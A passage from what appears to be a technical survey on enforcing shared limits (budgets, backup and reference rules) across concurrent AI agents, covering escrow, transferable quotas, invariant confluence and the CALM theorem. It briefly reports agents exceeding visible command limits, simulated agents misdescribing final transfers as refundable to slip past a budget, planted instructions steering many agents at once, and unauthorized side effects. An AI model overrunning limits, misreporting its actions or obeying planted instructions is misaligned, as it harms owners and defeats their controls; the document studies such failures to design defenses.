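Teams without any control ran 57 to 72 commands. Showing them the count lowered the median from 70 to 29, still well over the limit of 20. These agents carried on even though they could see they had passed the limit, and an overshoot that large can't come mainly from two agents acting at the same moment. The study is therefore good evidence that somebody has to enforce a shared limit, but weak evidence about how often simultaneous purchases break one.

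Dividing the commands between the two roles didn't hurt the work. Those teams fully passed the task in four of five runs, compared with two of five under the central count. The comparison is not quite fair, because the teams under the central count also had to meet an extra sign-off requirement, and five runs per group are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Reserving before spending

The idea of reserving part of a total comes from a 1986 paper. O'Neil, in *The Escrow Transactional Method*, borrowed the word "escrow" from banking, where it means setting money aside for a particular purpose. The method works as follows:

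1. A transaction asks the database to set aside a quantity q of some shared total. The request includes a test that must still hold afterward, such as "at least 0 remains".
2. The database keeps track of the lowest and highest values that the total could reach, depending on which outstanding requests commit and which abort. It grants the new request only if the test holds in the worst case and the tests of all earlier outstanding requests still hold too.
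3. If it grants the request, it lowers the lowest possible value by q. Other transactions can go on using the rest.
4. The transaction spends from the quantity it has reserved.
5. If the transaction commits, the database returns whatever it didn't use and deducts what it did use from the highest possible value. If the transaction aborts, the database returns all of q.

The table applies this to the $100,000 budget and adds an agent C, which is arranging a $10,000 refund that may fall through. The figures are the remaining budget in thousands of dollars.

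| Event | Lowest possible | If everything commits | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A reserves 45 | 55 | 55 | 100 |
| B asks for 60 and is refused, since the lowest value would be −5 | 55 | 55 | 100 |
| C registers the refund of 10 | 55 | 65 | 110 |
| A buys for 43 and commits, returning 2 | 57 | 67 | 67 |
| The refund arrives and C commits | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| B asks for 60 again and gets it | 7 | 7 | 67 |

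The refund raises the highest value immediately but raises the lowest value only when it arrives, so no agent can spend money that may never arrive. B's purchase eventually succeeds because the refund reduces A and B's combined net spending from $103,000 to $93,000.

Under escrow, a granted request can commit at any later time, regardless of which other granted requests commit or abort, or in what order. The approvals in the two-backup example didn't guarantee this. Granting a request under escrow changes the figures the database uses to check the next one, so a later request can't undermine an earlier grant.

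However, the database refuses some requests that would have turned out to be harmless. If A had abandoned its purchase, B could have had its $60,000 the first time. An earlier method made transactions wait in such cases, but transactions that wait for each other can deadlock. O'Neil's database therefore answers at once and leaves any retry to the program. O'Neil expected these borderline cases to be rare, because a business usually has plenty of an item until shortly before it runs out. Agents with tight budgets may be close to the limit much more often.

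O'Neil designed the method for transactions that take a long time, including ones that wait for a person. A clerk can enter an order as if it were final, tell the customer the price and delivery date, and keep the goods reserved while waiting for an answer. With ordinary locks, nobody else could use the stock record while the clerk waited. Similarly, a manager who takes an hour to approve A's purchase ties up $45,000 during that hour, but other agents can still spend the remaining $55,000. The database has to write the reservation to disk first, so that a crash can't release money that the manager believes is available.

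The method also works for some limits that aren't sums. O'Neil describes an airline whose customers ask for a window seat, an aisle seat or any seat. The airline can grant each request as long as it can still give everyone the kind of seat they asked for, and choose the seats for the flexible customers at the end. If it assigned seats as requests came in, it might give window seats to people who didn't care and later have to turn away people who did.

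### Fixed shares and transferable shares

With escrow, every reservation still goes through one central record. Quotas remove that need. Suppose there are m agents, the budget is B, and agent i has a quota Bᵢ and has spent sᵢ. If the quotas add up to B and every agent keeps sᵢ ≤ Bᵢ, then

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ ≤ B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₘ = B

Each agent, or a checker acting for it, can therefore test its own spending without any information about the others.

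If A and B each get a quota of $50,000, A can make its $45,000 purchase but B can never make its $60,000 one, even on a day when A buys nothing. Quotas of $40,000 for A and $60,000 for B allow B's purchase but block A's. No division allows both purchases, because together they exceed the shared $100,000 limit. A central ledger would let whichever agent came first go ahead, but with fixed quotas the owner must choose before knowing who will need the money.

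Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, made the shares transferable. Their "bounded counter" is a number that several data centers can change without contacting one another first. If the counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10, there are 30 rights to subtract 1, which the data centers divide among themselves. Subtracting 5 uses up five rights, and adding 5 creates five. In the paper's example, one data center starts with all 30 rights and gives ten to each of the other two:

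| Data center | Created | Received | Given away | Used | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The counter is now 40 + 1 − 11 = 30, which is 20 above the minimum, and 20 rights are left.

This is safe even when the data centers have outdated information about one another. Only a data center itself can use or give away its rights, so its record of the rights it has lost is always complete. That record may not yet include rights that another data center has sent it. Its estimate of the rights it holds can therefore be too low but never too high, and the worst result is that it refuses an operation it could have allowed. Each data center must handle its own operations on a counter one at a time, or two of them could use the same right. An agent that sends several tool calls at once would likewise have to check them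 against its share one at a time.

For a spending limit, the rights are permissions to spend. Suppose A and B share a $100,000 limit and start with $50,000 each, and B needs another $10,000 from A to make a purchase. If A hasn't bought anything, it can transfer the $10,000 and keep $40,000, and B can make its purchase. If A has already spent $45,000, it has only $5,000 to give, and B's purchase fails. Total spending stays within the limit in both cases.

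The backup rule also fits this scheme. There are two backups and at least one must remain, so there is only one right to delete, which either agent 1 or agent 2 can hold, but not both.

A data center that is running low on rights requests some from one that has more, so that shares don't sit unused. It requests half the difference between their shares, and no data center gives away more than half of what it has in response to such a background request. When Balegas and colleagues tested this across three Amazon data centers, most operations finished quickly without contacting another data center, with a few delays when a data center had to fetch more rights. The counter never passed its limit, but an ordinary replicated counter, where the program read the value and then subtracted, did so by a larger amount as the number of clients grew. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) uses the same kind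 of counter to keep a health system's budget from going below zero.

### How agents overspend in practice

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents running up unintended costs, from public issue reports on 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026. In one case, a user lost about $2,150. Khan chose projects partly because they had budget settings or reports of overspending, then searched for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". The catalog therefore shows that overruns keep happening, but not how common they are.

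Most of them also had nothing to do with dividing a budget. The full collection has 110 entries, including feature requests and gaps that developers acknowledged. Of these, 27 involve retries that never stopped, and only 11 involve an agent that delegates work to several others. These categories are rough, since two people who sorted the entries separately agreed only moderately. A simple cap on total spending would have limited the damage from a retry loop, but a cap is harder to enforce when several agents spend from it at once.

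Khan reproduced that last problem in a small program. Agents that shared an unprotected counter went over budget in all 30 runs. They stayed within budget in all 30 runs when the program locked the counter, and in all 30 when it divided the budget. Khan's software relies on the Rust compiler, which rejects any program that spends a budget after handing it to someone else. A correct program in another language would be just as safe, but the Rust compiler keeps the programmer from making this mistake by accident.

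Even simple division can go wrong. In *Concordat* (2026), software for running language-model agents, an agent that hands work to a helper transfers part of its own allowance to that helper. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent with $100 could give a helper −$20 and end up with $120. The two shares still added up to $100, but spending can't be negative, so the helper could not stay within its share and the one-line proof no longer applied.

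A system also needs to reserve part of the budget for each operation, not only check that the operation fits. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system that runs agents and controls their access to resources, does both. Its preliminary check rejects an operation that can't fit within the budget, but doesn't set aside any of the budget for operations that pass. Two operations could both pass this check and together exceed the budget, as the two deletions did. The reservation prevents this by recording, before an operation starts, the most it could use.

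### A budget for losses that nobody can recover

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, extended escrow from money spent to money at risk. In their example, a company has 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company limits its exposure, the money it could not get back through cancellations or refunds, to $250,000 per trading day. Then a supplier raises its prices, and every agent has good reason to buy immediately.

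Their software gives each order a charge, an estimate of the loss that would remain after every attempt to recover the money. The charge is set at the 95th percentile of that loss, a figure the real loss exceeds only 5% of the time. In the example, it is 52% of the order's value. The software reserves the charge before the order goes out, then confirms it once the order is final or cancels it if the order is withdrawn. The charge has to fit within the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company.

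The evidence comes only from simulations, with 300 runs for each setting. When checkers applied only the limits on individual agents, they correctly approved every order, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With the shared budget, the company never exceeded its limit, and its exposure averaged about half the limit. Without the shared budget, the overrun grew with the number of agents. Ten agents stayed within the limit, 200 exceeded it by a factor of 9.7, and 1,000 exceeded it by a factor of 48. The limit stayed at $250,000 while the number of agents grew a hundredfold, so the last figure is less alarming than it sounds.

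Refusing orders to stay within a shared budget can also hold up routine work. The shared budget let through all the routine orders before the price rise but only 14% of the orders during the rush. Afterward, even routine orders had to wait until the budget was renewed. When one workflow misbehaved, giving each workflow its own budget raised the share of work that a well-behaved one could finish from 48% to 89%.

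Equal quotas for all 50 agents would have worked badly. Each agent would get $5,000 of exposure, but the median order of about $15,000 carried a charge of about $7,800, so more than half of all orders would fail the check even on a quiet day. A mechanism that stopped all buying once losses reached the limit did little better, because it reacted only after the orders were final. It ended 3% over the limit with instant information and at more than twice the limit with delayed information.

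The simulation assumes that agents tend to act together, and some evidence supports this. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. When agents working on different tasks came across the same planted instruction, on average 84% of them took the same outside action. This suggests that a shared cause can make many agents act together, although the benchmarks tested attacks rather than price rises.

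### When the holder of a share disappears

An agent can crash while holding part of the budget. O'Neil considered a company that loses contact with a distant office during a hurricane. The money set aside for the deal there cannot be used until the connection returns, but the company can use the rest of its account. Similarly, when a data center is unreachable, the others cannot use its rights until it can be reached again.

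Taking back an unresponsive agent's share after a while is unsafe, as Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. Suppose an owner authorizes two payments, and a coordinator assigns one each to agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator eventually assumes that A has failed and gives A's payment to B, which makes it. Then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three payments when the owner authorized only two.

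A longer wait doesn't solve this, because the coordinator has the same information whether A's payment failed or is late. The usual protection against duplicate requests doesn't solve it either, because B's second payment is a new request rather than a repeat of A's.

In Zhu and Wang's protocol, every unit of the budget is always in exactly one of six states, so that

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + forfeited = issued

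Before a payment request goes out, the software moves its maximum possible cost into quarantine. If the receiving service returns a signed receipt, the software records the actual cost as spent and releases the rest. It releases the full amount only if the service proves that the payment never happened and has blocked the old request from taking effect later. Without either proof, the money stays in quarantine unless an administrator permanently writes it off. A lost reply can therefore waste part of the budget but can't cause anyone to exceed it. *Agent libOS* similarly deducts the maximum when it can't determine what an operation used.

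Delegation can also lead an agent to count the same money twice. When two branches of work come together, a reviewing agent might add the balances they report, even if both trace back to the same share. The protocol therefore merges shares only when they don't overlap.

The evidence consists of proofs, an automated search through small versions of the protocol, and tests that deliberately crashed two cooperating programs. Nobody has reported using the protocol in production. The proofs assume that every payment passes through the software and that the software is given each payment's maximum cost in advance.

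### What an escrow of risk would have to measure

Escrow limits the sum of the charges, which is useful only if the charges cover the harm. Let h(S) be the total harm from a set of actions S, and let c(a) be the charge for action a. A budget of B keeps the harm within B if, for every set S that could occur,

h(S) ≤ the sum of c(a) over all actions a in S

For purchases at a fixed price, both sides are equal. In other cases the inequality can fail in several ways.

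The cost of a call to a language model can't always be known beforehand because it depends on how much text the model produces. Khan's software therefore reserves an upper estimate, typically four to six times the real cost. At five times, calls that end up costing $20 in total reserve an entire $100 budget until they finish. Counting the input exactly removes most of this excess but adds one to two seconds per call. For models that bill for hidden reasoning, the limit on output doesn't limit the cost, so Khan's guarantee doesn't apply.

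It is safer to set charges too high than too low. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set all charges at half their correct value, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs, although the ledger showed nothing wrong. When they set them at four times the correct value, only 5% of the proposed spending went through, which an owner would notice immediately.

The agent shouldn't set its own charges. In the same simulation, agents that falsely described final transfers as refundable pushed the company over its limit in 77% of runs. The proposed software instead works out the type of action from the tool and service the agent calls, and charges the highest plausible rate for anything it doesn't recognize.

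The ledger must also count what the limit restricts. In Heng's first attempt at the TeamBench study, the limit was 20 commands, but the guard counted entries in the task's own record. Teams ran 22 to 67 commands even though the guard worked as designed.

Even if the charge for each contract is accurate, the charges may sum to less than the combined risk. Suppose each of two independent contracts has a 4% chance of losing $100,000 and otherwise loses nothing. The 95th percentile of each contract's loss is zero, so an escrow that used this measure would charge nothing for either. But the chance that at least one loses money is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so the 95th percentile of their combined loss is $100,000. The escrow would approve any number of such contracts without using any of the budget.

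Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge this weakness and mention expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, as an alternative. Each contract has an expected shortfall of $80,000. The expected shortfall of a group of actions is never more than the sum of the individual figures, even if the losses tend to occur together.

The ledger still depends on having the right odds for each action, and a shared cause can change those odds. When the simulated price rise also cut the share of money that the company could recover from 75% to 25%, the company exceeded its limit in 59% of runs while still within budget on the ledger. Raising the charges during the rush helped only if done almost immediately. With a delay lasting a tenth of the rush, the company still exceeded its limit in 39% of runs.

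Some actions do far more harm together than separately, such as reading the credentials file and then sending an email. To satisfy the inequality, the charges for the two actions would have to add up to at least the harm of a leak, and the email's share would be deducted from the agent's budget even when the email had nothing to do with the credentials. The one-bit record described earlier handles this case much better than a budget does.

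Finally, different harms may have no common unit. There is no agreed way to convert between a lost database, an hour of downtime and a leaked medical record. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest a separate budget for each kind of harm, and Zhu and Wang's protocol already keeps separate balances. An agent can't use what is left in one balance to cover an action charged to another unless the owner has approved a conversion rate. To approve one, the owner has to decide, for example, how many dollars a leaked record is worth.

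## Which rules can agents check locally without coordinating?

Agents can check a rule locally if changes that are valid separately always stay valid when combined. A ban on storing passwords in log files has this property, but a rule that at least one backup must survive does not. Bailis and colleagues call the property invariant confluence, and they proved that a system can maintain a rule without coordination if and only if the property holds. Coordination here means that a transaction waits for or communicates with other concurrent transactions before committing.

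### Merging separate copies

In their model, every transaction works on its own copy of the data it uses. If the changed copy satisfies the invariant, the transaction commits, and the system later merges the copy into the others. D₁ ⊔ D₂ denotes the merge of two states. In the basic version, a state is a set of versions of items, and merging is set union, so {v} ⊔ {w} = {v, w}. To delete x, a transaction adds a marker, ¬x, to the set without removing anything.

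The copies can be on the same machine. A copy represents what a transaction could have known, so for agents it corresponds to the state a checker read when it approved a step.

Call a state reachable if transactions and merges can produce it from the starting state, with every state along the way valid. A set of transactions T is invariant confluent with respect to an invariant I if, for all reachable states Dᵢ and Dⱼ with a common ancestor,

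I(Dᵢ ⊔ Dⱼ) is true.

Requiring a common ancestor excludes merges that could never happen. For example, IDs might be unique within each of two unrelated databases, but the same ID might belong to a different person in each. Merging the databases would break the uniqueness rule even if no transaction in T ever assigned an ID.

Invariant confluence depends on both the rule and the transactions. Removing people from a database can't create duplicate ID numbers, so removals are confluent under the rule that IDs must be unique. They are not confluent under the rule that at least one user must remain, which has the same form as the rule about administrators.

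### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 concerns systems with four properties:

- **Validity:** Every copy satisfies the invariant at all times.
- **Availability:** A transaction commits unless it chooses to abort or would break the invariant on its own copy.
- **Convergence:** If new writes stop and the copies can communicate, they eventually have the same contents.
- **No coordination:** A transaction's progress depends only on the data it reads, not on other transactions.

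A system can have all four for T and I if and only if T is invariant confluent with respect to I.

One direction of the proof describes a working system in which each server runs a transaction on its own copy of the data, tests the result, and commits only if it is valid. The servers exchange and merge their copies whenever they can. Every copy stays valid because the local tests reject invalid results and invariant confluence ensures that merging valid copies produces another valid copy.

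For the other direction, suppose that T is not invariant confluent but a system has all four properties anyway. Then two valid states S₁ and S₂ have a common ancestor but an invalid merge. Consider three runs from that ancestor:

1. Only the transactions that lead to S₁ run. Each is valid on its own copy, so availability requires the system to commit it.
2. Only the transactions that lead to S₂ run, and the system has to commit them for the same reason.
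3. Both groups run, on servers that can't communicate. One server has exactly the information it would have in run 1, and the other has what it would have in run 2, so both commit. When the connection returns, convergence requires a merge, and the merged state is invalid.

This contradicts validity, so no such system exists.

The theorem means that approving actions separately is safe only if every set of locally valid decisions is also jointly valid. Otherwise, the owner has to give up one of the four properties. Fixed quotas give up availability, because an agent that has used its share is refused even when the shared budget has money left. Locks give up freedom from coordination. Agents that never combine their work give up convergence. The theorem guarantees only that at least one possible run breaks the rule, so it doesn't show how often violations will happen.

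### Which rules survive a merge

Each agent can check for forbidden values in its own records without knowing what the others are writing. To see why, suppose the rule is that no record contains a value v, and that S₁ and S₂ are valid but S₁ ⊔ S₂ is not. Then some record r in the merged state contains v. Because merging is set union, r was already in S₁ or S₂, so one of them was invalid, which contradicts the assumption.

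The same argument fails for a rule that at least one backup must remain. Two agents both start with the backups {x, y}. One deletes x, which gives {x, y, ¬x}, where ¬x records the deletion. The other deletes y, which gives {x, y, ¬y}. Each state still has one backup, but their union, {x, y, ¬x, ¬y}, has none.

Bailis and colleagues classified 17 combinations of rules and operations this way. The table applies most of them to agents:

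| Rule | What agents do | Are separate checks enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record contains a forbidden value | Write records | Yes | A merge creates no new records |
| No two servers have the same name | Choose a specific name | No | Two agents can choose the same one |
| No two servers have the same name | Take any free name from their own range | Yes | The ranges don't overlap |
| Invoice numbers have no gaps | Take the next number | No | Two agents can take the same number, and separate ranges would leave gaps |
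| Every reference points to something that exists | Add references | Yes | The target can't disappear in a merge |
| Every reference points to something that exists | Delete a target | No | Another agent may be adding a reference to it |
| Every reference points to something that exists | Delete a target and everything that refers to it | Yes | No reference to it survives the merge |
| A counter stays under a cap | Raise it | No | Two increases can fit separately but not together |
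| A counter stays under a cap | Lower it | Yes | Lowering it moves away from the cap |
| Exactly one engineer is on call | Replace the engineer | No | Two agents can each add a different replacement |
| A list always includes a particular entry | Change the list | Yes | No valid copy has deleted that entry |

The rule about references appears three times with different answers, so an owner can't classify a rule without knowing what the agents will do.

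No algorithm can decide invariant confluence for arbitrary programs. Bailis and colleagues instead suggest looking up each pair of rule and operation in a list of known results and treating any pair not on the list as unsafe. This would suit agents whose tools have fixed, declared effects. An arbitrary shell command would usually not be on the list, so the agent would have to coordinate before running it.

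### Changing the action instead of the rule

An owner can sometimes avoid coordination by changing the action agents take. For example, if agent 1 names its servers `a1-001`, `a1-002` and so on, and agent 2 uses the prefix `a2-`, they can't choose the same name. Somebody has to assign the prefixes once, and the agents can no longer choose names freely.

Cascading deletion, which removes a record and everything that refers to it, is harder to transfer to agents. The proof assumes that the deletion still applies after the merge, so it also removes any reference that another agent was adding at the same time. A script that searches for references once and deletes what it finds would miss one added a second later. Even a correct cascade may be unwelcome, because it deletes the other agent's work to keep the rule.

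The opposite choice is to keep the new reference and undo the deletion. *IPA* (2018) describes an analysis that finds operations that could break a rule when run concurrently and adds effects to them that prevent this. For example, the action "add a link to this file" could also restore the file. If another agent deletes the file at the same time, the merge keeps both the file and the link, provided it gives restoring priority over deleting. This would be a poor choice if the other agent deleted the file because it contained secrets.

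Agents can check the backup rule locally if the owner names the backup that must survive. "Backup x must survive" is an instance of the last row of the table. Every checker rejects requests to delete x, so no combination of approved deletions can remove it. This is stricter than necessary, because it forbids deleting x even when ten other backups exist.

Another option is to let only one agent delete backups. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) shows that participants don't need to communicate about a choice that only one of them can ever make. As with shares of a budget, that agent must still handle its own requests one at a time.

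### Ten of twelve rules in a standard benchmark

Bailis and colleagues applied the test to the TPC-C benchmark, which models a wholesale supplier's business. Ten of its twelve invariants need no coordination. Seven of these require a stored total to match the entries behind it, and three require related records to agree. The two that do need coordination require order numbers to be sequential.

Those two rules still need very little coordination. In the researchers' prototype, a transaction did most of its work under a temporary number and received its official one just before committing. Waiting for official numbers used about 0.2% of processor time. On eight servers, the prototype processed up to 640,000 new orders per second, while ordinary locking leveled off at about 40,000. Agents could do the same by drafting an invoice under a temporary number, so nobody else has to wait while the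 model writes.

However, the result doesn't predict what share of agents' rules would be safe to check locally. The TPC-C rules mostly keep records consistent with one another as a fixed set of programs processes orders. The rules about backups, administrators and spending instead protect something that agents can use up, and all three fail the test. Benchmarks may also omit rules that a real business would need. In nine of 14 other benchmarks that Bailis and colleagues examined, the transactions involved no integrity rules, and they thought some benchmarks were probably underspecified.

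In real web applications, the share of rules that can be checked locally depends heavily on the operation. *Feral Concurrency Control* (2022) summarizes a 2015 study by Bailis and others of programs written with Rails, a web framework whose users often put such rules in the application instead of the database. The study found that 86.9% of the uses of Rails's built-in rules were invariant confluent when programs inserted records, but only 36.6% were when programs deleted them. *Alone Together* (2017) cites the same study for the claim that 13% of the invariants in 67 applications were at risk. That matches the share that were not invariant confluent under insertions, so the risk is probably much higher for programs, or agents, that often delete things.

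### The CALM theorem

A related result, the CALM theorem, tests whether new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. The name stands for "consistency as logical monotonicity". According to Li and Lee (2025), in *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency*, it began as a conjecture in 2010, and researchers later proved it for database queries. A problem has a consistent solution without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that more input can only add to the output. If f(i) is the output for input i, and i ≤ j means that j contains everything in i and possibly more, then

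i ≤ j implies f(i) ≤ f(j).

One of Li and Lee's examples is a program that detects deadlocks by collecting reports of which thread is waiting for which. If threads 1 and 3 are waiting for each other, a report about thread 4 can't change that, so the program can announce the deadlock at once. The claim that nothing refers to a file is not monotonic, because one new reference makes it false.

Whether enough of a shared resource remains isn't monotonic either. "There is enough left for a $60,000 purchase" can become false as soon as another agent buys something. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) gives the general case of two agents that share a budget of 100, where a later request by one can make an allocation to the other inadmissible. An alarm that goes off once the agents have spent at least $50,000 needs no coordination, because later purchases can't bring the total back down.

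The original theorem covers problems with one correct output for each input, but approvals often allow several. If either backup may go but not both, deleting x and deleting y are both acceptable outcomes. Hellerstein's criterion, Complete CALM, covers such cases. Let P(i) be the set of outputs permitted for input i, and let o ≤ u mean that u includes everything in o. The condition, called Lifted Monotonicity, is that for every i ≤ j and every nonempty finite set X of outputs in P(i),

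some u in P(j) satisfies o ≤ u for every o in X.

The system must always be able to reconcile the outputs it was allowed to give, both now and after more input arrives. Hellerstein proved that this holds exactly when separate runs of a system can always reach a common state. He also proved that invariant confluence is a special case of this condition, so the two tests give the same answer about a database rule.

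In the two-backup example, suppose the input is both deletion requests. The permitted outputs are to delete neither backup, only x, or only y. None includes both deletions, so the condition fails even before any new input arrives.

Hellerstein calls a decision a commitment if it permanently rules out an outcome that no remaining outcome includes. Deleting x is a commitment to keep y. Coordination is meant to enforce commitments, which helps show where a system needs it. If one component already controls which deletions may go ahead and in what order, the tools that carry them out don't need their own locks, which would only add delay.

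### How much of agents' work needs coordination?

Ju used CALM to estimate how much work several agents could do without coordination. Monotonic work, which needs no coordination, made up 74% of 65 business processes from a standard catalog and 42% of 13,417 tasks from a US government database of occupations. The 17 business processes that did need coordination all involved dividing a limited resource, such as a budget, staff or inventory.

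That last finding is partly a result of the method, which first checks whether the parts of a task draw on a shared pool and, if they do, assigns the category on that basis alone. The labels also depend on how one divides the work. When Ju reclassified ten of the business processes under other reasonable assumptions, three changed category. Dividing the resource in advance, as escrow does, can change a task's category.

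Ju also ran ten tasks with three language models, with and without an orchestrator, a model that assigned the work and reconciled the results. Without one, agents failed every run of the four tasks that involved a shared limited resource. This is unsurprising, because each agent knew only its own part of the task and nobody reviewed the combined result. On the other six tasks, 60% to 100% of runs succeeded without an orchestrator, depending on the task and model. Runs with an orchestrator used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens, so owners have a reason to avoid using one where they can.

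These figures don't show how many safety rules agents could check separately. Most of Ju's tasks produce something like a report or a plan, and an owner can combine reports more easily than changes to a live system.

### Live systems have no defined merge

All these results assume that somebody has defined how separate changes combine. In a database with several copies, the designers choose how to merge changes and build that method into the software. Agents usually have no such method, because their tool calls change live systems directly, and each kind of tool may combine changes differently.

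In practice, the later change often replaces the earlier one, as in the lost updates described earlier. Li and Lee proved that copies with the same inputs are guaranteed to reach the same state only if the result of merging doesn't depend on order or grouping, and merging a state with itself changes nothing. Overwriting doesn't meet these conditions because the result depends on which agent saves last.

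A row that the table marks as safe can become unsafe if agents overwrite shared data. Suppose two agents each add a report to a shared index and publish a page that links to that report. If the system merges their changes by set union, the index lists both reports. If each agent instead saves its own copy of the whole index, the later save erases the other agent's entry, and that agent's page now links to a report that the index doesn't list. This breaks the rule about references, even though both agents only added things.

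If agents overwrite each other's records, they can exceed a shared limit without the records showing it. Suppose agents A and B share a $100,000 limit, and a file records their total spending. Both read the file when the total is zero. A spends $45,000 and writes 45,000 in the file. B then spends $60,000 and replaces that figure with 60,000. The recorded total never exceeds the limit, but the agents have spent $105,000.

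Before using the table, an analyst therefore has to describe what each tool really does and how its effects combine with those of other tools. For a live system with only one copy of the data, a reasonable substitute for merging is to run all the approved commands. If separate checkers approve steps s₁ and s₂ in state D, both

I(s₁(s₂(D))) and I(s₂(s₁(D)))

must be true, and the same must hold for larger groups of steps in every order. The two deletions fail in both orders. The test also has to use the command that will actually run. "Add this entry to the index" and "save this version of the index" may look the same to the agent, but they combine differently with another agent's changes.

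Version control, which programmers use to combine changes to code, has a defined merge, but it sometimes fails. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) replayed pairs of proposed changes by coding agents. The text conflicted in 48 of 115 pairs from different agents and in 119 of 601 pairs from the same agent. The researchers deliberately included extra pairs from different agents, so the overall rate doesn't estimate how often conflicts occur in ordinary use. When changes conflict, somebody has to decide what the combined file should contain, which is a form of coordination.

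A text merge can break a rule that set union would keep, even if the merge succeeds. Suppose no file may contain both a server's address and its password. One agent adds the address near the top of a file, and another adds the password near the bottom. Each version obeys the rule, but the edits change different lines, so they merge without a conflict and the resulting file contains both. The proof for forbidden values doesn't apply because it assumes that a merge only collects existing records, and this merge created a new file that neither checker had seen.

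## Do the guarantees hold when rules are incomplete or actions bypass the checker?

The guarantees cover only written rules and the reads and actions that the system records. The owner of an agent system has to work with a much shorter list of rules than the complete one Eswaran and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

"Total spending stays at or below $100,000" is easy to turn into a test, because the checker only has to add up the purchases and compare the sum with the limit. "Do not weaken security" is much harder, because someone has to decide which settings count, such as open network ports, login requirements and access to folders. The word "weaken" also implies a comparison between the states before and after a step, but in Agentic Redux, the architecture in which one component tests every proposal, an invariant depends only on the resulting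 state.

An owner could avoid this by storing a baseline, such as the approved list of open ports, and requiring the current list to stay within it. But then nobody can open a port for a new service until someone updates the baseline, and the rule doesn't cover settings that the baseline leaves out.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, which introduced Agentic Redux, acknowledges this limit. If an invariant fails to express the real policy, the system still enforces it and behaves incorrectly in practice. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which applies logical rules to agents' tool calls, has the same limit. Its rules always produce the same result for the same case, but that result can be wrong if the rules omit an exception.

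Full serializability is the one remedy that doesn't need a list of rules, because it preserves any rule that every task keeps when it runs alone. But this requires agents to follow rules that nobody has told them about, and they often don't. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which the user leaves a constraint unstated but the agent could discover it by exploring. The best model passed 48.3% of them. The study dates from February 2026, so newer models may do better.

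*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests carried the highest risk, but the rate still averaged 8.4% on tasks with a trap and no ambiguity. Both benchmarks include difficulties on purpose, so the rates don't apply to ordinary office work.

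### Deriving rules from an expert's description

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* proposes a method for finding the rules. A human expert first describes the field in a standard vocabulary, the Basic Formal Ontology, which covers the things in it, the processes they go through and the roles they have. A language model can then derive the invariants from this description:

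1. It lists every policy rule in the description. Each one gives at least one invariant.
2. It lists the preconditions of every process and turns them into invariants of the form "this process can't happen unless these conditions hold".

The model also specifies which parts of the state each invariant refers to. If they are all in one agent's part of the state, that agent can enforce the invariant. The central component has to enforce invariants that involve several agents' parts of the state, such as the budget limit.

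A reviewer can check the list of invariants by following the central object through its life. In one of the paper's applications, reporting security flaws to the affected software's makers, a flaw passes through eight phases: submitted, acknowledged, assigned, patch development, patch review, embargoed, disclosed and resolved. At each transition, the reviewer asks whether the invariants together block everything the expert would consider wrong. If no invariant stops a flaw from going straight from "assigned" to "disclosed", the reviewer adds one.

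The paper lists nine invariants for this application, and two of them show how hard it is to get such a list right. The embargo rule forbids publishing a flaw until the company has released a patch and the embargo has ended, unless the flaw is already public. The patch rule also forbids publishing without a released patch, but makes an exception if the embargo has ended and there is still no patch. Because every invariant has to hold, the embargo rule blocks publication even when that exception applies, so a company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never releasing a patch.

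The embargo is configurable, so the working code may avoid this conflict. But the life-cycle check wouldn't reveal the conflict, because it detects only bad transitions that no rule blocks, not good ones that a rule blocks.

The evidence for the method is the author's own experience with seven fields, which the author calls a small sample. The method also suits work with a central object and known phases better than open-ended programming, where each task may have different rules. Mraz and colleagues give the example of a code repository that must compile and pass its tests. A test suite is a kind of written rule, but it covers only what its writers thought to test.

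Language models can also write faulty rules. In *AIR* (2026), GPT-5 wrote safety rules after seeing three examples by developers. The rules worked well overall, but some fitted only particular examples and others were too abstract to apply, so the study concludes that people must check them. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that uses a model to turn written policies into checks on tool calls. Of 91 candidate rules from a leading model, six read an argument that the tool doesn't take.

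Software can reject such rules automatically. To find rules that are well formed but wrong, NOMOS tests rules against recordings of the agent's earlier runs. These tests can show that a rule blocks normal work or misses a recorded attack, but they can't show that it would miss something that isn't in the recordings.

### Reads that nobody recorded

Locks, optimistic validation and CoAgent's notifications all depend on knowing what each agent has read. Databases can often work this out from the query. Lyu and colleagues point out that a general program is harder to divide into reads and writes, and that a command can affect more than the items it names. For example, one change to a Kubernetes cluster can make the cluster's own control software change other things.

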